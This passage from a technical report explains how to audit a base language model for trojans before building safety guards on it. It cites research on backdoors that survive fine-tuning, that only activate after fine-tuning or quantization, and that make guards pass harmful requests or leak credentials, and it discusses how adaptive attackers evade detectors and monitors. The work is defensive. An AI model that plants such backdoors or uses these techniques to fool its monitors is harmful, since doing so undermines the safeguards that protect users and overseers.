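If two detectors each miss 20% of trojans and their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. That calculation doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who can design one trojan to escape both. Combining detectors helps against such an attacker only when escaping one makes it harder to escape the other, or when escaping both makes the trojan work less well.

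Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two methods of hiding the whale trojan from weight comparison. One made the trojan's trace in the activations easier to read, which would have made it harder for an attacker to escape both weight and activation comparison. With the simple logit lens, the best whale-related word rose from 131st to 4th. The other method left the model's outputs unchanged, so there is little reason to think it would interfere with removing the activation trace on ordinary text. Running both kinds of detector still helps against an attacker who has prepared for only one. But the researchers did not test a model with both evasions, and it would be unwise to assume that running both detectors would catch it.

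Adding a trigger search helps because it looks for the payload, which the attacker can't remove without giving up the trojan. But the attacker can still choose a trigger the search doesn't cover, such as a long phrase or a subject the auditor didn't list.

The auditor has to investigate a model when any one detector flags it if the attacker is to be forced to escape them all. If the auditor waits for all of them to agree, the attacker needs to escape only one. Investigating every flag leads to more false alarms. Four independent detectors that each flag 5% of clean models would together flag about 19%. To keep the total at 5%, each detector must flag only about 1.3% of clean models, and at that stricter threshold it will miss more trojans.

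An auditor can also make the tests harder to predict. Haselhorst and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know which ordinary prompts the defender would use for matching. An auditor can preserve that advantage with little effort by choosing the prompts and the reference model after the checkpoint is released and keeping them private.

### Questions to ask about an adaptive test

A paper's claim that its detector resists adaptive attackers may rest on one weak attack. An auditor should ask:

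- Did the attacker know the exact score and threshold, or only the general idea? Khilar's scan withstood several attackers who avoided some of its layers, then failed against one who targeted its formula.
- Did the trojan still work? The paper should give the attack success rate beside every detection result.
- Did the researchers fix the detector before building the attacks? Khilar chose which layers to scan after seeing one of the attacks, and did not test the final rule on attackers built later.
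- Did any repair raise the false positive rate? A detector that lists ten candidates will catch more triggers than one that lists a single candidate, but it will also list more harmless words.
- Did the test include a false verdict from a guard, in a model of similar size? None of these four language-model studies tested that payload against an adaptive attacker.
- Did anyone other than the detector's developers try to defeat it? Developers may stop looking once their own attacks fail.

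For the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope, no published test answers all of these questions well. The team could run a small test by asking a colleague to plant a false "safe" trojan in a copy of the base and try to hide it from one of the planned scans. Without such a test, the audit record should list the scan's detection rate against a malicious supplier as unknown, even if its rate on ordinary trojans is excellent.

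## Testing the guards derived from the base

A guard can have a trojan even if its base checkpoint passed an audit. The audit covered only the base's weights, and the guard either has different weights or uses the same ones for a new purpose. The audit may have missed a trojan that survives the conversion, the base may behave normally until someone fine-tunes or compresses it, or the guard's own training data may be poisoned. A trojan in the base also may not carry over to the guard, because ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removes it.

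There appears to be no published experiment that plants a false "safe" verdict in a base checkpoint, builds several kinds of guard from it and measures how often each one fails. The trojans in Hughes and colleagues' guards came from the guard training, not from the base checkpoint. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, chatbots and topic classifiers.

### Trojans that survive fine-tuning

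Early work on image models suggested that fine-tuning might be enough to remove a trojan. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that fine-tuning the whole model removed trojans from pretrained image encoders. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), researchers fine-tuned a trojaned classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A trojan from poisoned data faded slowly, and one written into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data. Only a trojan built into the network's architecture remained, and an auditor can rule that out by running the weights with trusted code for a standard architecture.

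In language models, a trojan's survival depends heavily on whether the attacker prepared for the fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a trojan in three coding models. When the comment "# |TEST MODE|" appeared in code, the model issued a command that sent a credentials file to the attacker. The researchers then trained the models as an innocent developer would, first on clean examples of successful work and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded solved tasks.

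In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) worked with smaller models that judged the sentiment of a sentence but refused to answer when the trigger was present. They fine-tuned these models on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics. Both teams compared an ordinary trojan with one designed to persist. The table shows how often each trojan still worked.

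| Model | Ordinary, after clean fine-tuning | Ordinary, after later training | Built to persist, after clean fine-tuning | Built to persist, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

Before the clean training, the ordinary trojan worked every time in the three coding models, 46% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 87% of the time in Llama-3.2-1B. In the coding models, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the trojan's success rate, and reinforcement learning did not remove what remained. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so a change of a point or two is not meaningful. The attacker knew what kind of work the developer wanted the model to do but had no access to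 the developer's data.

Cui and colleagues also tested a trojan made by editing the weights directly. In Llama-3.2-1B it worked 49% of the time at first and 55% after both rounds of training. This is the opposite of the traffic-sign result, so an auditor shouldn't assume that edited weights are fragile. Mixing in clean examples of the original task, a common precaution against forgetting, helped the persistent trojan survive. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its success rate fell to 67% after training on programming and mathematics alone, but stayed at 100% when the researchers added the clean examples.

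Someone who only poisons web pages can't tune a trojan in this way, but the trojan may still persist. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trojan's success rate after all the clean training rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These rates were measured with 32 attempts per prompt, so they are not comparable with those in the table. A trigger made of ten rare punctuation marks had a success rate of only 10.5% in the largest model.

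*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports the experiment most like building a guard. Its trojan makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the trojan still worked about 40% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one made from a clean base, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A trojan that makes a guard wrongly answer "safe" might survive less well, because guard training directly teaches the correct verdicts. In the two larger models that Cui and colleagues tested, training on the trojan's own task nearly eliminated the ordinary trojans but didn't affect the persistent ones.

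*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a trojan that lets the supplier of a base model extract the data later used to fine-tune it. The extracted text matched that data more closely as the number of training passes rose from one to ten, so more training is not always safer. A guard's training data may include confidential examples of attacks, so the scope should also list data extraction as a payload.

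### Trojans that fine-tuning switches on

A base can also pass every behavioural test because its payload is dormant. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared models that behaved normally when released and misbehaved after a user fine-tuned them on harmless data. The fine-tuning is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after releasing the model. They tested small models, Phi-2 and the versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion weights, with three payloads: mentioning McDonald's in answers, obeying harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The table gives the share of responses with the payload before and after fine-tuning on four public datasets.

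| Payload and model | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Obeying harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Obeying harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
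| Refusing harmless requests, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | Not tested |
| Refusing harmless requests, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | Not tested |

Some of the increase in obedience is normal, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B on programming raised its obedience rate from 4.4% to 42.7%, but the prepared model reached 89.9% on the same data.

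The researchers also made a dormant payload that needed a keyword. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B mentioned McDonald's in 0.1% of answers to prompts containing "sudo". After fine-tuning, it did so in 40% to 68% of them, and in no more than 0.4% of answers to prompts without the word. A trigger search on the released checkpoint would have found nothing even if it had included "sudo".

These results show a weakness in the sample scope, whose test fine-tune uses 5,000 plain instructions. General instructions were the only kind of data that left the advertising dormant, probably because they train the model to answer without it. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also matters. In repeated runs on medical questions, the advertising rate averaged 43.6% at the usual learning rate, 0.6% at twice that learning rate and 4.8% at a fifth of it. The auditor should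 therefore run a second test fine-tune with the guard's real data and settings, and test the resulting model after a few hundred steps as well as at the end.

Gloaguen and colleagues found two checks that an auditor can run on the base with less compute. Storing the weights of the 1-billion-parameter model with 4 bits each instead of 16 raised the advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, though 8 bits had no effect. Adding random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%, but noise a quarter as strong left it at 0.6%, so the auditor should try several strengths. The auditor should also run the checks on a clean model for comparison, because heavy noise damages any model. Nobody has tested these checks on a model above 3 billion parameters or against an attacker who expected them. Image encoders can also carry trojans. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes one that stays dormant until a user adapts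 the encoder to a new task.

### Trojans that compression switches on

Teams often compress a guard before deploying it, because it has to check every message. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, and pruning deletes some of them. Merging, which combines the weights of two models, also changes a model without further training. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) made models that behaved normally as released and misbehaved after any of these changes. They tested three payloads and 13 methods of compression or merging on four models with about 4 to 8 billion weights each. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the payload appeared at least 20% of the time. The highest rate they report before compression or merging is 6%.

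One payload was a complete trojan, meant to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in Chinese after the phrase "In arcane parlance". The model never did this as released, but when it was quantized to 4 bits with any of five common methods, it answered in Chinese on 78% to 96% of triggered prompts and still answered in English when the phrase was absent.

A team learns little about one compressed version of a model by testing another. The quantization method GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to round the weights. A model with a payload that inserts a brand name did so 16% of the time after 4-bit GPTQ with one set of sample text, and 82% to 95% of the time with three others. With 8 bits the rate was 3%. The team therefore has to test the exact file it will deploy, and test again if anyone changes the compression settings.

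### Trojans from the guard's own data

Even a clean base gives no protection against poisoned guard data. A few dozen poisoned examples were usually enough in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues.

The poison may also look harmless. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes poisoned examples whose only answer is a word of agreement such as "Sure". They contain no harmful answer for a filter to find, but after fine-tuning, the trigger can lead the model to continue with harmful text. In guard data, a poisoned example would be a harmful request labelled "safe", which looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. A reviewer could collect all these mistakes and check whether they share a word, a topic or a labeller.

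### What comparing a guard with its base can reveal

In the earlier equation, a guard's weights were the trojan-free base $W_0$ plus a trojan $T$ in the base and the change $F$ from clean guard training. Poisoned guard data adds a further change, $N$:

$$\begin{aligned} W_{\text{guard}} &= W_0 + T + F + N \\ W_{\text{guard}} - W_{\text{base}} &= (W_0 + T + F + N) - (W_0 + T) = F + N \end{aligned}$$

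$T$ still cancels, but a trojan from the guard's data remains in the difference. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) includes a defence that starts from the same subtraction and so would also miss $T$.

A dormant payload is harder to locate. Its preparation also cancels because it is part of the base. Only $F$ remains, and it may look like ordinary training. But the guard now behaves differently from the base, so comparing their verdicts can reveal the payload even if comparing their weights does not. The table gives invented counts of harmful requests, out of 100, that each model labels "safe" when "marigold" is present.

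| Origin of the trojan | Base | Guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from the base | 88 | 85 | −3 |
| Dormant until fine-tuning | 3 | 70 | 67 |
| Added by the guard's data | 3 | 90 | 87 |

The inherited trojan is the one that barely shows in the last column. The counts themselves would alarm an auditor who had already thought to try "marigold", but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to look for differences and would find none.

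For an inherited or dormant trojan, it is better to compare the guard with one trained on the same data from another developer's base model, as is already done to confirm a detected trojan.

### How different guards inherit a trojan

A full fine-tune can change every weight, so it is the most likely to overwrite an inherited trojan, but also the most likely to activate a dormant one. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), which studies robot-control models, reports that trojans in the parts that fine-tuning changes most worked only 10.8% of the time afterwards, while trojans in more stable parts survived.

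A low-rank adapter leaves the base weights frozen, so all of $T$ remains in the model. Training can teach the adapter to counteract the trojan's effect, but nothing in clean data specifically rewards this, and removing the adapter fully restores the trojan. However, fine-tuning with an adapter is less likely to activate dormant payloads. Gloaguen and colleagues found an advertising rate of 8.8% on medical questions after fine-tuning with an adapter, compared with 43.6% after fine-tuning all the weights. On mathematics, the rates were 3.6% and 26.1%. A downloaded adapter may also carry its own trojan, which *The 'Sure' Trap* reports can survive merging with a harmless adapter.

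Training an activation probe doesn't change the base at all. A trojan there certainly survives, and what matters is whether the trigger affects the probe's score. If the trigger shifts the activations from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the score before the final scaling becomes

$$w \cdot (x + \delta) + b = (w \cdot x + b) + w \cdot \delta$$

Suppose the probe flags scores above 0 and a harmful request normally scores 2. If $w \cdot \delta$ is −3.5, the score drops to −1.5 and the probe misses the request. A trojan could have this effect without being designed to. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted trojans that make chat models obey harmful requests. Harmful requests with the trigger produced activations much like those of harmless requests, although in the first layer they still resembled those of other harmful requests.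 They did not test a probe, but the result suggests that the trigger that makes a model obey might also hide the request from a probe on the same model. A second probe on an early layer might still catch it.

Monitors that read an agent's whole transcript are exposed to more text that an attacker can influence. In the experiment by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, the trigger was a comment in a file that the agent happened to open, and a monitor would read the same comment. The trigger's position can also affect whether it works. After clean fine-tuning, the ordinary trojan in the 7-billion-weight model worked 20% of the time with the trigger at a random point in the transcript, but only 2% of the time with it at the earliest possible point. An auditor who always puts candidate triggers in the first message could miss one that works elsewhere.

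### A re-test procedure

The team can test the classifier, adapter and probe planned in the sample scope in this order.

1. Save several copies during each guard's training and test them as well as the final one. The trojans of Zhan, Lyu and colleagues became weaker and stronger again during clean fine-tuning, so one early test is not enough.
2. Scan each guard separately. Greedy token search suits the classifier and the adapter. For the probe, the auditor can look for tokens that push the scores of harmful requests below the threshold, which doesn't require the model to write anything.
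3. Pool the candidate triggers from the base audit and all three scans, including the ones that did nothing on the base. A dormant trojan would have ignored its trigger there.
4. Replay every candidate on every guard, at several positions in the text, alongside unrelated words of similar length and rarity.
5. Compress each guard exactly as it will be deployed, then repeat the scans and the replay. For the probe, this means compressing the model whose activations it reads.
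6. Replay anything suspicious on a guard with the same training data and another developer's base.
7. Repeat the tests whenever the team retrains a guard, changes its compression or merges in another adapter.

The scope's rule for abandoning the base, 30 changed verdicts in 100, is too lenient for testing guards because it could miss a weak inherited trojan. Suppose a guard normally passes 3% of harmful requests, and the trojan's trigger makes it pass 7% of the others. With the trigger, the guard would pass about 10 harmful requests in 100. By chance, it would pass 7 or fewer about one time in five, and about 3% of harmless candidate triggers would reach 7. With 1,000 requests, the expected counts are 98 for the real trigger and 30 for a harmless candidate, which are easy to tell apart. Replaying 40 candidates on three guards, before and after compression, would then take 240,000 short runs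 for each position, about a fifteenth of the runs in the token look-up by Hughes and colleagues.

### Removing a trojan and what remains

Several recent methods try to remove a trojan without first identifying its trigger. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Locphylax, in which the defender plants known trojans in the suspect model. The unknown trojan's activations then tend to cluster with those of the known ones, and fine-tuning the model to restore its normal answers weakens both. The method reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% and changed accuracy on clean inputs by no more than 0.5%. But if a trigger still worked on 4.41% of requests, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one past the guard.

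Neuron pruning removes a small part of the network instead. The method of Li, Han and colleagues searches for tokens that make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, finds the neurons most responsible and disables them. Across six models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. A trojan that worked 66% of the time would still work about 3% of the time afterwards. This worked much better than when Hughes and colleagues pruned half of a model's attention heads, probably because the new method selects neurons for their role in the trojan. Li, Han and colleagues assumed that the payload is obedience to harmful requests, and they did not test the method on a guard's verdicts.

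A third method, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, dilutes the trojan by merging the suspect with a clean model trained on a small amount of trusted data. It also adds neutral explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. It reduced attack success by up to 98%. The method was designed for a user who hands a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and suspects the company. If the base itself has the trojan and the "clean" model comes from the same base, a simple average of the two gives

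$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + T + F) + \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + T + C) = W_0 + T + \tfrac{1}{2}(F + C)$$

where $C$ is the change from the trusted training. The inherited trojan remains at full strength, although the same average would halve a trojan that came from the guard's data.

These rates come from the developers of each method, and the repairs in NIST's contest were much less successful. Without the trigger, an auditor also cannot measure whether a repair worked. Repairs change the weights, and both fine-tuning and pruning can activate a dormant payload, though the pruning that did so in the experiments by Zhan, Egashira and colleagues removed far more of the model than 0.1% of its neurons. A team might reasonably use one of these methods as an extra precaution on a guard that has passed its tests, and then rerun the tests, but it should not use one to repair a base that has failed.

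## Working out how much trust a clean audit earns

Even if the audit and all the re-tests find nothing, the team needs to know how likely it is that the base has a trojan, because every guard built from that base depends on the answer. The calculation has three inputs, none of them well known: the chance of a trojan before the audit (the prior), the detection rate and the false positive rate.

### The chance that a trojan remains

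If $\pi$ is the prior, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{trojan} \mid \text{clean audit}) = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

This example assumes a 1% prior, chosen purely for illustration, and no false positives. Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 fixed-output trojans, a detection rate of 0.878. At that rate, if 1,000 of 100,000 checkpoints had trojans, the scanner would flag 878 of them and pass the other 122, along with all 99,000 clean checkpoints. A checkpoint that passes would therefore have a trojan about 0.12% of the time.

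If an adaptive attacker made the trojans and the scanner caught only 10% of them, it would pass 900 of the 1,000 trojaned models. A model that passed would then have about a 0.9% chance of containing a trojan, hardly lower than before the audit.

Writing the rule with odds separates the effect of the audit from the prior:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

A clean result divides the odds of a trojan by about 8 at the higher detection rate and by 1.1 at the lower one. The table shows the remaining chance of a trojan, again assuming no false positives.

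| Prior | Detection rate 87.8% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

The prior probability that the checkpoint contains a trojan matters as much as the detector, and there is no good data on it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as estimates of how common trojans are. A team can at least repeat the calculation with several priors. If it would use the checkpoint with a prior of 0.1% but reject it with a prior of 10%, the decision depends on a guess about the supplier, and further scanning may not settle it.

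### How little the test samples establish

The figure of 0.878 comes from only 41 models. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 36 out of 41 it runs from about 74.5% to 94.7%. With a 1% prior, the chance of a remaining trojan is then somewhere between 0.05% and 0.26%.

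Even that range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 41 models as independent cases. They came from seven model families, many differed only in random seed or fine-tuning method, and all had the same payload. The group closest to the 8-billion-parameter base in the sample scope is Llama-3.1-8B, where the scanner caught 10 of 12. That gives an interval of 55% to 95% for the detection rate, and at the lower end, a clean audit still leaves a 0.45% chance of a trojan. These trojans were also inserted by fine-tuning, so the rate for a base poisoned during pretraining could fall outside any of these intervals.

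On the clean side, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models. The highest false positive rate that would still produce that result 5% of the time is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

A false positive rate of 21% raises the chance that a model with a clean audit has a trojan only from 0.12% to 0.15%, but it makes a flag much weaker evidence. If there were no false positives, every flagged model would have a trojan, but with a 21% rate and a 1% prior, only about 4% do. This is why a flag has to go through the confirmation procedure. To show that the false positive rate is below 5%, a team would need to scan 59 clean models without a false alarm.

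### Which trojans are left

Real trojans would come from a mix of attackers. Suppose adaptive attackers made 100 of the 1,000 trojaned checkpoints, and people who didn't try to evade the scanner made the other 900. At the detection rates above, the scanner would pass 90 of the 100 and about 110 of the 900. The chance of a trojan after a clean audit would be 0.2%. Adaptive attackers would account for 45% of the remaining trojans, up from 10%, because the scanner mostly catches trojans that weren't designed to evade it.

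An audit is worth running because it stops people who publish a trojan made with a well-known recipe. The test by Bullwinkel and colleagues included two trojaned models downloaded from a public repository, and the scanner caught both. An audit also makes things harder for some more careful attackers, since hiding a trojan from a scan can damage it. But a clean result isn't enough to rely on, because a malicious supplier can scan the finished model before release. Someone who poisons web pages can't do that, so an ordinary detection rate is a fairer guide to that attacker.

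However, the division by 8 applies only to trojans like the ones in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed triggers and left adaptive attackers out of scope. A clean result barely changes the odds for trojans whose detection rate is close to zero, including any poison that enters later with a guard's own training data. How much of the prior lies with attackers and triggers that the audit covered therefore matters more than whether the detection rate is 88% or 92%. A clean audit gives a lot of assurance to a team that mainly fears careless copies of published attacks, but very little to one that mainly fears a capable supplier.

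### Three guards on one base

Suppose a deployment has three guards and blocks a request if any of them flags it. If each guard misses 5% of attacks and the misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control system for high-risk AI, gives a bound for guards that share a cause of failure. If that cause is present with probability $\gamma$, and the guards fail independently when it is absent, then

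$$P(\text{all miss}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2\varepsilon_3$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the miss rate of guard $i$. Let the shared cause be a trojan in the common base. After the clean audit in the first example, $\gamma$ is 0.12%, and the joint figure rises from 0.0125% to about 0.14%, roughly elevenfold. Adding a fourth or fifth guard on the same base can't bring it below 0.12%.

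The example assumes that the trojan survives in all three guards, that the trigger defeats each of them every time, and that the attacker knows the trigger. The table varies these assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that all three miss | Compared with independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| No shared trojan | 0.0125% | 1 |
| Shared trojan, audit detects 87.8% | 0.14% | 11 times |
| Shared trojan, audit detects 10% | 0.91% | 73 times |
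| Shared trojan, no audit | 1.01% | 81 times |
| Audit detects 87.8%; the trojan survives in all three guards half the time and otherwise in none | 0.07% | 6 times |
| Audit detects 87.8%; only one attack in 100 comes from someone who knows the trigger | 0.014% | 1.1 times |

As the last row shows, the trojan helps only people who know about it, and the guards work as well against everyone else as they did in testing.

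The elevenfold increase also applies only to a single attempt. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would get at least one past three independent guards about 1.2% of the time, and the possibility of a trojan raises that only to about 1.4%. But a trojan changes how the failures cluster. Instead of getting an occasional attack through, the attacker can get any request through, as often as needed, and nothing unusual will appear in the guards' logs.

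### Guards make the same honest mistakes

Independent misses are an unrealistic baseline. For two guards with correlation $\rho$ between their misses, the exact figure is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

Two guards that each miss 5% would both miss 0.25% of the time if the correlation between their misses is $\rho = 0$, and 1.2% of the time if $\rho = 0.2$. With three guards, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three miss. If every pair has a correlation of 0.2, that rate can be anything from zero to 1.2%, depending on how many of the requests missed by one pair are also missed by the third guard. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this holds generally. In one test it describes, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while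 a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

Guards also seem to miss many of the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested four guards from different developers and three monitors that read the protected model's activations. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than they would if their errors were independent. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, the best single guard missed 153 of the 344 harmful requests that the protected model refused in one wording and answered in another. All seven together missed 184, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep the total false alarm rate at 1%.

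In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around one model. They used measurements of each safeguard alone to estimate how often harmful requests would get past the full stack, and the estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to test it. The same approach predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Much of the overlap in the safeguards' failures seemed to come from some harmful requests being easier than others to get answered, whatever the safeguard.

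If three guards jointly miss 1% of attacks for ordinary reasons, a 0.12% chance of a shared trojan raises the total miss rate by about an eighth. So the elevenfold figure overstates how much a trojan adds to the average miss rate of real guards. But if the trojan exists, the figure doesn't overstate the harm, because ordinary misses affect only scattered requests, while a trigger might work on any request.

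A team can measure how often all its guards ordinarily miss the same harmful request by running them on the same set of requests. If every request in a set of about 3,000 is caught by at least one guard, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.1% for requests of that kind. The set would almost certainly not contain the trigger for a trojan the guards share, so the team has to estimate that risk from the audit.

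### Building one guard from a different base

Most of the evidence suggests that building one guard on another developer's base does little to stop guards from sharing ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture about 8, so most of the excess agreement remained between unrelated models. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across developers.

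Later studies mostly agree. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on one set of questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors on estimation problems had a correlation of 0.59, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the correlation depends heavily on the task and the scoring method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports 0.43 for models from six laboratories under one scoring method and 0.21 under another.

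Of these studies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is the closest to a guard's work, because it tested models on judging which of two answers was better. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an error correlation of 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on safety data. On the general questions, frontier judges from different developers were about as correlated (0.42) as judges all from Google (0.40). A frontier judge and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, so a difference in capability may reduce error correlation more than a difference in developer does.

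This also happens outside AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

These studies all measured honest mistakes. A planted trojan is a secret of one supply chain, and there is no reason for another developer's model to respond to it unless both models learned it from the same web pages. Suppose the team moves one of its three guards to a second base with its own 0.12% chance of a trojan. An attacker who knows the first base's trigger still has to get past the third guard, which misses 5%. Leaving out the tiny chance that both bases have trojans known to the attacker, the joint figure is

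$$0.0125\% + 0.12\% \times 0.05 + 0.12\% \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.019\%$$

This is about 1.5 times the independent figure, compared with 11 times for a single base. If one trojan in ten came from poisoned pages that both developers had crawled, the result would be about 0.03%, which is still a large improvement. The improvement would hold even if the guards' ordinary mistakes overlapped as much as before.

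The benefit of a third guard built from a different base depends on how the deployment combines verdicts. Under majority voting, two guards from the trojaned base would outvote the third and let the request through. The system has to block a request, or send it to a person, when even one guard flags it.

A team that uses a second base also has to audit it, train on it and run it, and the resulting guard may be worse. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found very different trade-offs between missing unsafe text and blocking safe text. A team whose base is a Llama model could instead start from an existing guard with a different base, such as ShieldGemma, built on Google's Gemma, or Granite Guardian, built on IBM's Granite (both listed in *Opir*, 2026).

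In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to choose among candidate bases using only the models' outputs. They used a file-compression program to measure how differently two models organise their text. Across 38 models, above-chance agreement on wrong answers was about half as high for the most different pairs as for the most similar. They did not test guards, so a team should use the measure to shortlist bases and then count joint misses directly.

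### Writing the result into a safety case

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. It describes two types. An inability case is an argument that the system can't cause the harm at all, while a red-teamed case rests on people trying hard to defeat the safeguards and measuring how difficult it is. A clean audit belongs in the second type. It records a search that found no trojan, so its value depends on how good the search was.

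The audit should therefore support one narrow premise of the safety case. No current method can justify the claim "The base checkpoint has no trojan." The table gives wording for the base in the sample scope, assuming the Microsoft scanner was one of the scans.

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The listed scans found no trigger, of the kinds tested, that makes the test guard pass at least 30 of 100 harmful requests |
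| Evidence | One scanner caught 36 of 41 trojaned test models (95% interval 74–95%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones (rate could be up to 21%); results of the team's own scans on planted trojans follow |
| Remaining chance | With an assumed prior of 1%, about 0.12% for trojans like those in the test and about 0.9% if the scan catches only 10% |
| Not covered | Writing styles; situations that develop over several messages; payloads that some other fine-tuning or compression would switch on; a supplier who trained against these scans |
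| Must stand beside it | Provenance checks; re-tests of every guard in its deployed form; a guard from another base; monitoring; limits on what the system can do without separate approval |
| Lapses when | Anyone retrains, merges or compresses a guard, or a better detector appears and the team has not yet run it |

Limits on what the system can do matter because some attacks leave the checkpoint unchanged. Matsuoka describes malicious instructions that enter an agent's stored memory or plug-ins after release, where a scan of the weights can't find them. Matsuoka recommends controls that work however the attack arrives, including a permission system outside the model that determines which actions the agent may take, and backups the agent cannot alter. These controls would also limit the damage from a trojan the audit missed.

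Shah and colleagues advise developers to identify the assumptions behind a safety case and have a red team attack them. The red team should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that they are less likely to share blind spots, and it should get extra advantages to make up for a real attacker's greater effort. Here the assumption most worth attacking is the detection rate. The colleague who plants a trojan for the adaptive test could plant several, and the share that the auditors catch could then replace the guessed 10%.

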